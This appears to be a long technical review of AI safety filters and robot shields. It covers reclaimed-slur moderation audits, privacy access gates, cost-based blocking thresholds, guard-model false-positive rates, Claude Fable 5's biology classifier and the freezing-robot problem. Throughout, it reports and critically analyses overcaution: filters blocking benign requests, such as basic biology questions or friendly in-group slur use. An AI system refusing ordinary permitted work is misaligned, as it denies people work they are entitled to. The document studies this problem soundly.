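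Two studies from 2026 use a set of 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected the posts and asked 21 people to label them, each from the community targeted by the slur they labeled. The annotators said whether the word was reclaimed or derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and whether they would want a filter to report the post as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, assuming first that the post's author belonged to the targeted group and then that the author did not.

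Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, on these posts. They also tested Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier that many platforms have used. The correct answer for each post was the annotators' majority view on whether the slur was reclaimed.

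Overall agreement with the majority was poor, with Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only with extra instructions. WildGuard, which was designed for requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, could not distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses. It flagged every reclaimed use and almost every derogatory one, which gave it an accuracy of 37%.

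A reasonable written policy didn't prevent such errors. Llama Guard 3's definition of hate covers content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race, which should exclude friendly use of a slur within the group it targets. The model still flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and the anti-gay slur, and usually labelled them as hate.

### Telling the model who is speaking

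Chance and Chang also tried a more detailed prompt. In it they defined reclaimed and derogatory use, told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group, and explained eight possible contexts for a slur, such as quotation, sarcasm and defending someone against an insult. This improved the decisions of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildLlama, a fourth general-purpose model. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard can't take such instructions.

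ShieldGemma scores text against a written policy, so the researchers used a different method. They added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, and ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Most of the gain came from greater leniency. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were 0.15 and 0.13, so the system had barely become better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

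This experiment can't show how much the author's identity helped, because the longer prompt changed several things at once. It also corrected a mismatch between the labels and the shorter prompt. The annotators had assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, but the shorter prompt didn't mention this, so the models were answering a slightly different question. The researchers didn't tell the models each post's purpose but asked them to identify it from eight options, and the best accuracy was 41%.

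The systems in the audit are fairly old, and several are small, so the results are better evidence about the filters that platforms can readily install than about what the best current models could do.

### Disagreement within a community

The annotators' answers make it harder to say which verdict is correct. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues measured agreement among the annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually look for an alpha of about 0.8.

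| Question | N-word | Anti-gay slur | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Is it reclaimed, and in what way? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The audit simplified the second question to "reclaimed or not". Even then, agreement on the n-word was −0.025, no better than chance. The audit's low scores for the n-word are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the posts, because no system could be expected to match a majority reliably when its members hardly agreed with each other. This disagreement does not explain WildGuard's results, because a filter that flags everything is not distinguishing reclaimed uses from other uses.

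Some of the disagreement comes from missing facts. The annotators saw only the text, not the author's profile or the rest of the thread. One post said that certain women wanted "a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. More context could settle cases like this.

Other disagreements would remain even with complete information. In interviews, a trans participant said they did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans. Others described how their upbringing, country or age group had shaped what they found acceptable. The researchers recruited only six to nine annotators for each slur, through networks for people who work in AI, so the exact figures may not apply to these communities as a whole, though a more varied group would be unlikely to agree more.

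A majority label hides this disagreement and can also depend on who votes. Suppose 60% of a community would leave a post up and 40% would report it. If five randomly chosen members vote, there is a 32% chance that most of them will want to report it. With 21 voters, the number in *CASE-Bench*, the chance falls to 17%. More voters make the label a better guide to what most people think, but two in five members still disagree with it.

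An alternative is to record the share of annotators on each side, as the *CASE-Bench* dataset does, and compare the filter's score with that share. Chance and colleagues did this for Perspective API. For posts containing the n-word, its score differed from the share of annotators who would report the post by an average of 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. In effect, the classifier scored these posts as if no author were Black. For the b-word, the difference was slightly smaller when the author belonged to the group the word targets (0.18 against 0.22). Some errors were unrelated to identity. The anti-gay slur is also British slang for a cigarette, and a remark about smoking 20 at once scored 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it.

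For some norms, the most useful context is the author's identity, which a filter arguably shouldn't have. These results might suggest that filters should estimate it, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. A platform would have to infer people's race or sexuality to decide which words they may use.

### Who may know what

Privacy norms depend just as much on the people involved, but institutions often record the relevant facts. The main theory, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information. It describes each flow by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality or consent. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) uses the example of a worker who knows about a colleague's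 chronic illness. A specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist might ask about it, and most people's answer would depend on who asked, even though the information is the same.

A filter can represent part of a context-dependent norm as a simple function. *NeuroFilter* (2026) defines a rule ψ(a, ρ) that is 1 if it is appropriate to disclose attribute *a* to someone in role ρ, and 0 if not. For a hospital, ψ(diagnosis, treating doctor) would be 1 and ψ(diagnosis, employer) would be 0, but someone still has to supply these values.

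A filter can use a language model to judge each case. In *Privacy in Action* (2025), the model first lists every flow of information in a task, with its sender and recipient, and then judges whether each is appropriate. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) cites research in which agents were mostly right when asked whether a disclosure was appropriate, but still often leaked information while carrying out instructions. Judging the flows in a separate step addresses this weakness.

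*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) takes the decision away from the model. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant for a patient's medication list. Before the assistant receives the document, a gate checks whether its label allows nurses to read it. If the document is about a patient, the gate also checks whether that patient is assigned to this nurse. If either check fails, the assistant never gets the document and so can't reveal it. The gate ignores the wording of the request, so rephrasing it can't change the decision.

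The researchers tested the gate on a fictional clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, or 2,520 person-document pairs. It permitted 259 and denied 2,261, exactly as their policy required. This shows only that they had programmed the rules correctly. In a more informative test, language models wrote the labels instead of a person.

The models were fairly good at describing what a document contained, choosing the right sensitivity category for 78–86% of documents across seven configurations. They were much less consistent at listing who may read it, and their lists were exactly right for 23–80% of documents. Using the models' labels, the gate released between 9 and 64 documents that it should have withheld under the policy, and refused between 26 and 100 that it should have released. With GPT-5.4's labels, it leaked the fewest documents but blocked the most legitimate requests, at 39%.

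One person wrote the original labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable alternatives. For example, only doctors may read the ten most sensitive records in this clinic, but another clinic might also allow nurses. But when the models labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote over the five attempts didn't reliably help.

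In a separate test without the gate, the models judged 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts on 87.8% of them but permitted 11 of the 20 that the law prohibited. Because so few were prohibited, a model that permitted every disclosure would have scored over 90%.

The gate is reliable because it checks so few things. It uses roles and assignments as a proxy for the purpose of a request, which it doesn't check separately. If a patient stops breathing and a nurse from another ward needs to know the patient's allergies, the gate blocks the request, just as it would block one from a colleague who was merely curious. The hospital could add an emergency override, but the gate would need a trustworthy signal that there is an emergency.

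Someone also has to set the policy. Thornton and colleagues assign this task to an accountable person or institution, and note that HIPAA doesn't specify which nurse may see which patient's record. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) adds that laws don't always reflect the norms people live by, and that surveys of individual preferences can miss the collective side of privacy. A gate can perfectly enforce a hospital's rule that relatives may learn the visiting hours but not the diagnosis, but while some families will be grateful for the rule, others will think it wrong to keep a mother's illness from her children.

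## Setting the threshold, and the cost of overblocking

Guard models and probabilistic shields usually estimate how likely a violation is, and a developer has to choose the probability at which the filter acts. A lower threshold blocks more violations, but also more acceptable behaviour. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which differs greatly between a weapons request and a tactless remark.

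### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability that a proposed action breaks the rule. If the filter blocks the action, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_block. If it lets the action through, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_miss. Blocking is cheaper on average when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_block,

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

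The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so neither needs an absolute value. Suppose that helping one person build a weapon is as bad as refusing 1,000 harmless questions. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the assistant should refuse a request that has even a 1-in-500 chance of being harmful. For a rule of manners, wrongly withholding a useful reply may be worse than sending a slightly rude one. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 3/4, and the filter should withhold a reply only if it is more than 75% likely to be rude.

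| Cost of a miss, compared with a wrongful block | Threshold | Action with a 10% chance of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as high | 0.001 | Block |
| 10 times as high | 0.09 | Block |
| Equal | 0.50 | Allow |
| One third as high | 0.75 | Allow |

A threshold low enough to prevent catastrophes is therefore too low for enforcing politeness. At 0.001, the filter would block every reply it rated more than 0.1% likely to be rude, which probably includes most jokes, condolences and criticism. At 0.75, the assistant would answer a weapons request that the filter rated 70% likely to be harmful. A developer who adds "be polite" to a guard model's list of rules needs to give that rule its own threshold.

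The harm from each kind of error also depends on the situation. Suppose the hospital robot reaches a doorway where two people are standing, and its filter estimates a 0.8 probability that passing would interrupt them. If an interruption counts as 1 unit of harm and needlessly delaying a routine delivery counts as 0.5, the threshold is 0.33 and the robot should wait. If the medicine is urgent and a needless delay counts as 20, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the robot should go through. A variable threshold can therefore handle some cases that would otherwise need a written exception.

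But if the probability of an interruption were 0.99, the robot would have to wait under this formula even with the urgent medicine, which is absurd. This happens because the formula assigns no harm to a correct block. That is reasonable for weapons, because refusing a real weapons request loses nothing worth protecting. The urgent medicine, however, arrives late whether or not the two people were talking, so p · C_miss should be compared with the full harm of the delay. An interruption does at most 1 unit of harm and the delay does 20, so the robot should never wait. For any norm that other considerations can outweigh, designers have to count the harm from correct blocks as well.

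The formula also treats all violations as equally bad. Suppose a reply has a 50% chance of being mildly tactless, with a harm score of 1, and a 2% chance of deeply hurting a grieving user, with a harm score of 30. Sending it causes an average harm of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If the chance of deep hurt is 6% instead, the average harm more than doubles, to 2.3, while the total probability of a violation rises only from 52% to 56%. A guard model that reports only this total would give the two replies nearly the same score.

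Finally, p has to be a real probability, so about three in four of the replies that a filter scores at 0.75 should break the rule. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to check this roughly, but a check at 0.001 takes many thousands, because only one example in a thousand should be a violation. Developers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold from the number of false positives they are willing to accept, as Sharma and colleagues did for Anthropic's classifiers against weapons requests. Such a limit still implies a judgement about how bad a false positive is relative to a missed violation, but nobody has to state it.

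The meaning of p is also less clear for social norms, because raters disagree. It could be the share of people who would object. At a threshold of 0.75, the assistant would then send a remark that 70% of people find offensive. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give more weight to avoiding offence, at least for some remarks.

### When violations are rare

When violations are rare, most of the messages that even an accurate filter blocks are acceptable. If 100 messages in a million break a rule, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will block 95 violations and about 5,000 acceptable messages. Only about one in 54 blocked messages will have broken the rule.

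Whether this is a good result depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The table compares the total harm from mistakes with and without the filter, using the same harm ratios as before. One unit is the harm from one mistake of the less harmful kind.

| Rule | Violations per million messages | Cost without the filter | Cost with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (a miss costs 1,000, a wrongful block 1) | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
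| Manners (a miss costs 1, a wrongful block 3) | 100 | 100 | 15,000 |
| Manners (a miss costs 1, a wrongful block 3) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 16,750 |

For weapons, the filter reduces total harm by 90% despite its 5,000 false alarms. For a rule of manners that people break equally rarely, the same filter causes about 150 times as much harm as having no filter. The filter is worthwhile there only if at least 1.6% of messages break the rule.

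Some rude behaviour is that common, so this argument doesn't apply to every filter for manners. But it is optimistic to assume that such a filter could catch 95% of violations with so few false alarms. None of the systems in Chance and Chang's audit came close to that on reclaimed slurs. Filters for hazards can have a lower false-alarm rate than the one in the example. Anthropic's newest classifiers, for instance, refused only about a tenth as large a share of real traffic.

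### False positive rates in recent tests

XSTest is a popular test for overblocking. It has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as "bomb" in a question from a student who doesn't want to bomb a test. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, report that their guard model ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts and missed 3.0% of the harmful ones. Before deciding, ARBITER writes down the most plausible harmless and harmful readings of a prompt.

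A faster successor, LR-GUARD, compares the two readings without writing them out. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe prompts on XSTest and missed 4.5% of harmful ones. It wrongly flagged 10 prompts and its predecessor 12, so the difference means little.

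The same versions of the two models were much less reliable on one of the other test sets.

| Test set | False positive rate, ARBITER | False positive rate, LR-GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| ToxicChat | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| WildGuardMix (the source of their training data) | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 38.5% | 40.1% |

Versions of the models trained on examples from AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged only 13.5% and 16.5% of its harmless prompts. The jump to about 40% is therefore probably due in part to differences between datasets in the boundary between harmless and harmful prompts, which a model learns from its training examples. A low false positive rate shows that the model's classifications match the labels in that test. Rules of manners are likely to transfer even less well from one set of labels to another.

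These results also show how rare violations lower the share of flags that are correct. On AEGIS2.0, 74% of the prompts that ARBITER flagged were harmful, even though it wrongly flagged 38.5% of the harmless ones. On ToxicChat, it wrongly flagged only 5.2% of the harmless prompts, yet just 56% of its flags were correct. The published rates imply that about 54% of the prompts in AEGIS2.0 are harmful, but only 7% of those in ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations. A developer who looks only at the share of correct flags could easily conclude that the model works better on AEGIS2.0.

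*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on the reasoning and answers that four language models produced in response. On prompts, F1 ranged from 0.40 for the first Llama Guard to 0.91 for PolyGuard-8B, which wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones. The models' answers were harder to judge. The most balanced guard on answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe ones and missed 10.6% of unsafe ones.

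More than half of the prompts in TRACE are unsafe, whereas the earlier example had only 100 violations in a million messages. If PolyGuard-8B kept the same error rates there, it would catch about 90 of the violations and wrongly flag about 91,000 acceptable messages, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. These error rates are somewhat uncertain because most of the labels used to measure them came from a majority vote among three language models.

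Of the other guards, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged a much larger share of safe content than the share of unsafe content they missed, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did the opposite. Developers can sometimes correct this imbalance by moving a filter's threshold, but doing so always trades one kind of error for the other.

Changing the threshold can't fix a filter that is too strict about one thing and too lenient about another. Wu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, but let crude sexual material through because the text was comic fiction. WildGuard shows a similar pattern across studies. It missed a lot of unsafe content in TRACE, but flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's audit, which tested it outside its intended domain. A lower threshold would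 catch more of the unsafe content, but the filter would still flag people who use slurs in a friendly way.

### Specialists bear most of the cost

A filter with a low average false positive rate can still be nearly unusable for one group of people. Sharma and colleagues found a false positive rate of 1.50% on easier chemistry questions and 26.05% on graduate-level ones. Advanced chemistry looks more like weapons chemistry, so classifiers have more trouble telling them apart. The researchers say larger classifiers reduce the gap, though these also cost more to run.

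If questions at the same difficulty level are equally and independently likely to trigger the filter, someone who asks ten easier questions has a 14% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, compared with 95% for someone who asks ten graduate-level questions.

These failures hardly affect the overall figures. Suppose that 0.2% of an assistant's messages are advanced chemistry questions, and that the filter wrongly flags 26% of these and 0.01% of everything else. The overall false positive rate would look excellent, at about 0.06%, even though the filter would wrongly flag about one in four of a working chemist's advanced questions.

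Filters for social norms can concentrate their errors on people who have good reasons to use words that usually signal a violation, such as counsellors, people reporting harassment, and members of a group who have reclaimed a slur. A developer can detect this only by measuring errors for each group separately.

### The Claude Fable 5 biology case

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, with almost all biology questions blocked. When a safety classifier fires, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

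In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the safeguards as stricter than ideal and warned that benign requests would sometimes trigger them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that some legitimate scientific work could be handled by the weaker model, and that the company expected this to happen less as testing continued.

Anthropic explained its reasons more fully in August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's tests indicated that it could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic had similarly judged that Mythos 5, the version of the model for vetted users, could significantly help even well-resourced attackers if it ran without safeguards.

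Harmful biology is also hard to distinguish from useful biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. People who want to do harm can exploit this overlap by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

In the formula, C_miss was enormous. If helping to cause an epidemic is a million times as bad as refusing a biology question, the threshold is about one in a million. Checking that a classifier can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-million risk would take many millions of labelled requests. Blocking nearly the whole subject avoids the need for this precision. Anthropic describes a safety margin of this kind, in which the classifier blocks requests that are very likely benign.

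The company also compared this policy with delaying the release, which would have kept the model from everyone for weeks or months. A biology student who got Opus 4.8 instead was not much worse off than before the launch, and programmers and lawyers could use the new model straight away. Compared with a delay, a very broad filter was a reasonable temporary measure.

Many users still found it ridiculous. According to Silicon Canals, a technology news site, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that "What are mitochondria" triggered the classifier, as did questions about mRNA vaccines and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that it fired on practically the first turn of new coding sessions. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking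 became a running joke and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. An interrupted session can waste hours of work, while a fallback that users only joke about does little harm, and the number of fallbacks alone does not distinguish between them.

Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It also checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and research that could serve good or bad purposes.

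In August, Anthropic announced that in its own tests, biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. The system still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

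The 85% figure is ambiguous. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch page for the next version, applies it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second reading, a researcher might notice almost no improvement.

Neither version shows how many dangerous requests the classifier missed. Suppose 10,000 requests triggered fallbacks under the old classifier, and ten of them were dangerous. After an 85% cut, 1,500 fallbacks remain. Those 1,500 could include all ten dangerous requests or only two, and Anthropic's check that the classifier still "generally" fires doesn't measure how many were missed.

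A filter can also block less because its rule has changed. Anthropic reported that with Fable 5.1, its cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this drop came from a decision to let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had restricted. The new rule may well be better, but this part of the drop is not evidence that the classifier has become more accurate.

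Anthropic has kept the stricter limits on biology for the general public. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Verifying users is a sensible way to supply missing context. A question about growing a virus is much less likely to be malicious if it comes from a verified vaccine laboratory, so p falls and the system can answer without raising the accepted level of risk.

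The rule in this case concerns a hazard, even though applying it depends on who is asking and why. For a rule of manners, no comparable catastrophe justifies a wide safety margin. An assistant that refused to discuss funerals in case it said something tactless would make the same mistake as the mitochondria filter.

### The freezing robot problem

Overblocking can stop a robot completely. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. A robot planning a route through a crowd predicts where each person might go and avoids all of those places. In a dense enough crowd, every route crosses one of them, so the robot stands still or makes pointless detours.

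Suppose the hospital robot must stay 1.0 m away from people, and two visitors are standing 2.5 m apart. If we ignore the robot's width, as in the earlier distance example, the two forbidden zones are 0.5 m apart. But the visitors may move, so the planner adds 0.2 m to each zone's radius for every second it looks ahead. The zones meet after 1.25 seconds. A robot that needs two seconds to reach the gap therefore has no permitted path through it, even if the visitors stand still.

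A limit on total risk has a similar effect. If passing each person carries an independent 1% risk of a collision and the limit for the whole route is 5%, the robot may pass five people but not six. Raising the limit would get it moving again but would also allow more collisions.

Trautman and Krause argue that a robot could know exactly where everyone in a dense crowd would walk if it weren't there and still find no way through, because people leave no gaps for it. Pedestrians get through because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the planner could account for some cooperation.

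Later experiments supported this. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports 488 runs in a university cafeteria. With a cooperative planner, the robot did about as well as one under human remote control, at densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one, so leaving cooperation out of the model made the robot more dangerous as well as less useful.

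A filter can stop a robot from finishing its task even when there is no crowd. Feng and colleagues' robot, for example, ran out of time under vague instructions to be careful. A test that counted only violations would have given that filter a perfect score. Evaluators also need to record unfinished tasks and delays, and preferably ask people nearby whether a stationary robot was in their way.

Freezing is especially likely when a designer turns a soft norm into a hard minimum distance. If the robot must stay 1.2 m away from everyone and a nurse is walking down the middle of a corridor 2.4 m wide, it can never pass her. A person in a hurry would say "excuse me" and squeeze past. This breaks the norm about personal space, but if the penalty for that is 1 and the penalty for delaying the medicine is 3, the robot should do the same, provided it can avoid touching her. The designer can keep a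 strict limit against contact and add a penalty for coming too close, instead of using one distance both to prevent contact and to protect personal space.

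## What the filter does when it fires

A filter's threshold determines when it fires, but the harm from a false positive depends on how the filter responds. If the hospital robot slows down for two people who turn out not to be talking, it loses a second, whereas turning back would make the medicine late. The choice of response matters most for soft norms, because much of the behaviour they cover is only slightly inappropriate.

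### Seven responses

Suppose the robot is about to pass a nurse a little too fast, and the chat assistant has drafted a good letter with one tactless sentence.

| Response | The robot | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Stops | Writes no letter |
| Mask the action | Takes its next choice, such as going round | Picks a different sentence |
| Make the smallest correction | Passes at exactly the speed limit | Changes a word or two |
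| Switch to a fallback | Hands over to a cautious backup controller | Hands over to a weaker model |
| Rewrite the output | Plans a new, slower route | Redrafts the letter in a gentler tone |
| Ask a person | Waits for the nurse to wave it through | Asks the user whether to keep the sentence |
| Let it pass with a warning or a recorded cost | Passes as planned and logs the excess speed | Delivers the letter with a note about the sentence |

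Refusing treats a small lapse exactly like a serious one. That is fine for weapons, but here it throws away a whole letter because of one sentence. Masking is just as blunt, though it does little damage if the policy's next choice is nearly as good. The cost of a fallback depends on how good the backup is, as users of Fable 5 found with their biology questions. Rewriting keeps most of the behaviour but can change its meaning. (Safe-completion training instead teaches the model itself to give the safe part of an answer.)

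Asking a person is worthwhile only when it is unclear whether an action is a violation and asking carries a small loss. Take the earlier rule of manners, where a missed violation has a loss of 1 and a wrongful block has a loss of 3. If asking has a loss of 0.5 and always gets the right answer, it has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a violation is between 0.5 and 0.83. If asking has a loss above 0.75, it is never worthwhile. For some norms, asking is itself a violation, such as when a robot would have to interrupt two people to ask whether it is interrupting them.

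The mildest response is to advise the policy and leave the decision to it. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) describes a component that recommends the next action and, like a satellite navigation system, adjusts its advice if the policy does something else. The work is theoretical, but it covers goals with no deadline, such as "apologise eventually", which ordinary shields can't enforce. The drawback is that the policy may ignore the advice.

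### Putting a price on the speed limit

The smallest correction can also come in degrees. In the earlier example, the robot was 1.6 m from a person and requested 1.0 m/s, and the barrier function cut this to 0.6 m/s. To soften that limit, a designer can let the robot exceed it at a price of w times the squared excess. The filter then chooses the speed u that minimises

(u − 1.0)² + w(u − 0.6)².

The first term measures how far the filter changes the request, and the second is the price of exceeding the limit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

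u = (1 + 0.6w) / (1 + w).

With w = 1 the robot moves at 0.8 m/s, halfway between the request and the limit. With w = 9 it moves at 0.64 m/s. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same kind of program for cars, with an extra variable for how far the car may break the barrier condition.

Unlike the hard filter, this one distinguishes small violations from large ones. Doubling the excess quadruples the penalty, so small lapses are barely penalized and large ones are penalized heavily. The designer can also vary the penalty with the context, for example w = 1 for urgent medicine and w = 9 for clean towels.

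The soft filter, however, no longer guarantees a minimum distance. If the robot keeps requesting 1.0 m/s as it approaches, the hard filter never lets it come closer than 1.0 m, but the soft filter stops it only at 1 − 1/w metres.

| Price w | Speed at 1.6 m | Distance at which the robot stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 m/s | 0 m (contact) |
| 9 | 0.64 m/s | 0.89 m |
| 99 | 0.604 m/s | 0.99 m |
| Hard limit | 0.60 m/s | 1.00 m |

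With w = 1, the robot halves its distance from the person every 1.4 seconds. A higher w reduces the intrusion, but no finite w removes it. The result also depends on the speed the policy requests. If the policy requests 2.0 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s, the robot with w = 9 stops at 0.78 m.

Penalizing the excess itself, instead of its square, can restore exact compliance. If the second term is c(u − 0.6), the robot in the example keeps to 0.6 m/s once c reaches 0.8. With a smaller c of 0.4, a request for 1.0 m/s becomes 0.8, while a request for 0.7 becomes 0.6. The filter then corrects the small lapse completely and the large one only halfway, which seems the wrong way round for manners. The squared penalty with w = 1 would turn the request for 0.7 into 0.65.

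### Keeping the collision limit hard

Combining a strict limit against contact with a penalty for coming too close, the remedy for the freezing robot, works here too. Suppose a second barrier function keeps the robot at least 0.5 m away by capping its speed in m/s at the distance in metres minus 0.5. At 1.6 m the cap is 1.1 m/s and has no effect, so the robot with w = 1 still moves at 0.8 m/s. At 1.0 m, the speed set by the penalty and the hard cap are both 0.5 m/s. At shorter distances the cap is the lower of the two, and the robot never gets within 0.5 m.

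If collisions also only carried a penalty, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving controller that works this way. The controller applies squared penalties for breaking rules in four tiers (safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency), with much higher penalties for the upper tiers. Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are hard. The researchers acknowledge that a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can outweigh a safety violation, and that compliance with even the safety rules settles just below 100%. They kept the squared penalty because it made the calculation more reliable.

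In tests on 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller complied with 16 safety and traffic rules about as often as the human drivers in the recordings, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. But it did 2.9 points worse at staying off surfaces that cars can't cross and 2.3 points worse on speed limits, mostly in the hardest scenes. This would be a good record on rules of courtesy, but even a small shortfall on a safety rule can cause a crash.

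The argument for softening safety rules is that hard ones can conflict and leave the robot with no permitted action. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a robot arm working next to a person. If the arm can't avoid both the person's head and their hand, the filter keeps the limit around the head hard and relaxes the one around the hand, with a penalty for doing so. Designers may therefore need to decide which limit to relax even when all of them are safety limits.

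Another option is a strict ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rulebook as a set of rules, some ranked above others, each with a number for how badly a behaviour violates it. One behaviour is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule that it violates less. This works for ranking collisions above courtesy, but it is too rigid for two soft norms. If personal space ranked above punctuality, coming one centimetre too close would be worse than delivering the medicine an hour late. Ranking the rule against contact above everything else and giving the other norms weights lets the filter trade soft norms against each other without trading contact for courtesy.

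Designers can also limit how long a violation lasts. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025), a system may break its soft constraint for at most a set time, must satisfy it again on reaching its goal, and must satisfy the hard constraint throughout. The hospital robot might be allowed three seconds inside a person's personal space, enough to pass but not to loiter. This restores a guarantee, but the limit doesn't depend on how close the robot gets, so three seconds at 10 cm would count the same as three seconds at 90 cm.

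### Shields that weigh the cost of interfering

A barrier function can measure how much it changes a speed, but many shields choose between separate actions, such as waiting or going round. These shields are usually designed to minimise interference, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that they give every interference the same weight. Replacing "turn left" with "turn right" therefore counts as much as cancelling a delivery.

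Quantitative shields, which date from 2019, put a cost on interference and weigh it against a measured benefit. They minimise the long-run average of

λ · (cost of interfering) + (1 − λ) · (cost of the resulting behaviour),

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a controller is about to give a green light to a nearly empty road. Overruling it would reduce the cost of queues by 4, and interfering costs 1. With λ = 0.5, the shield gains 2 and pays 0.5, so it overrules the controller. With λ = 0.9, it would gain 0.4 and pay 0.9, so it doesn't. (A real shield also accounts for later traffic.)

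In early simulations, a shield with a low λ interfered often and made traffic worse, because its model of the junction was much cruder than the trained controller. With a moderate λ, the shield improved on the controller alone. The same probably applies to manners, so a crude filter for tact should rarely overrule a capable language model.

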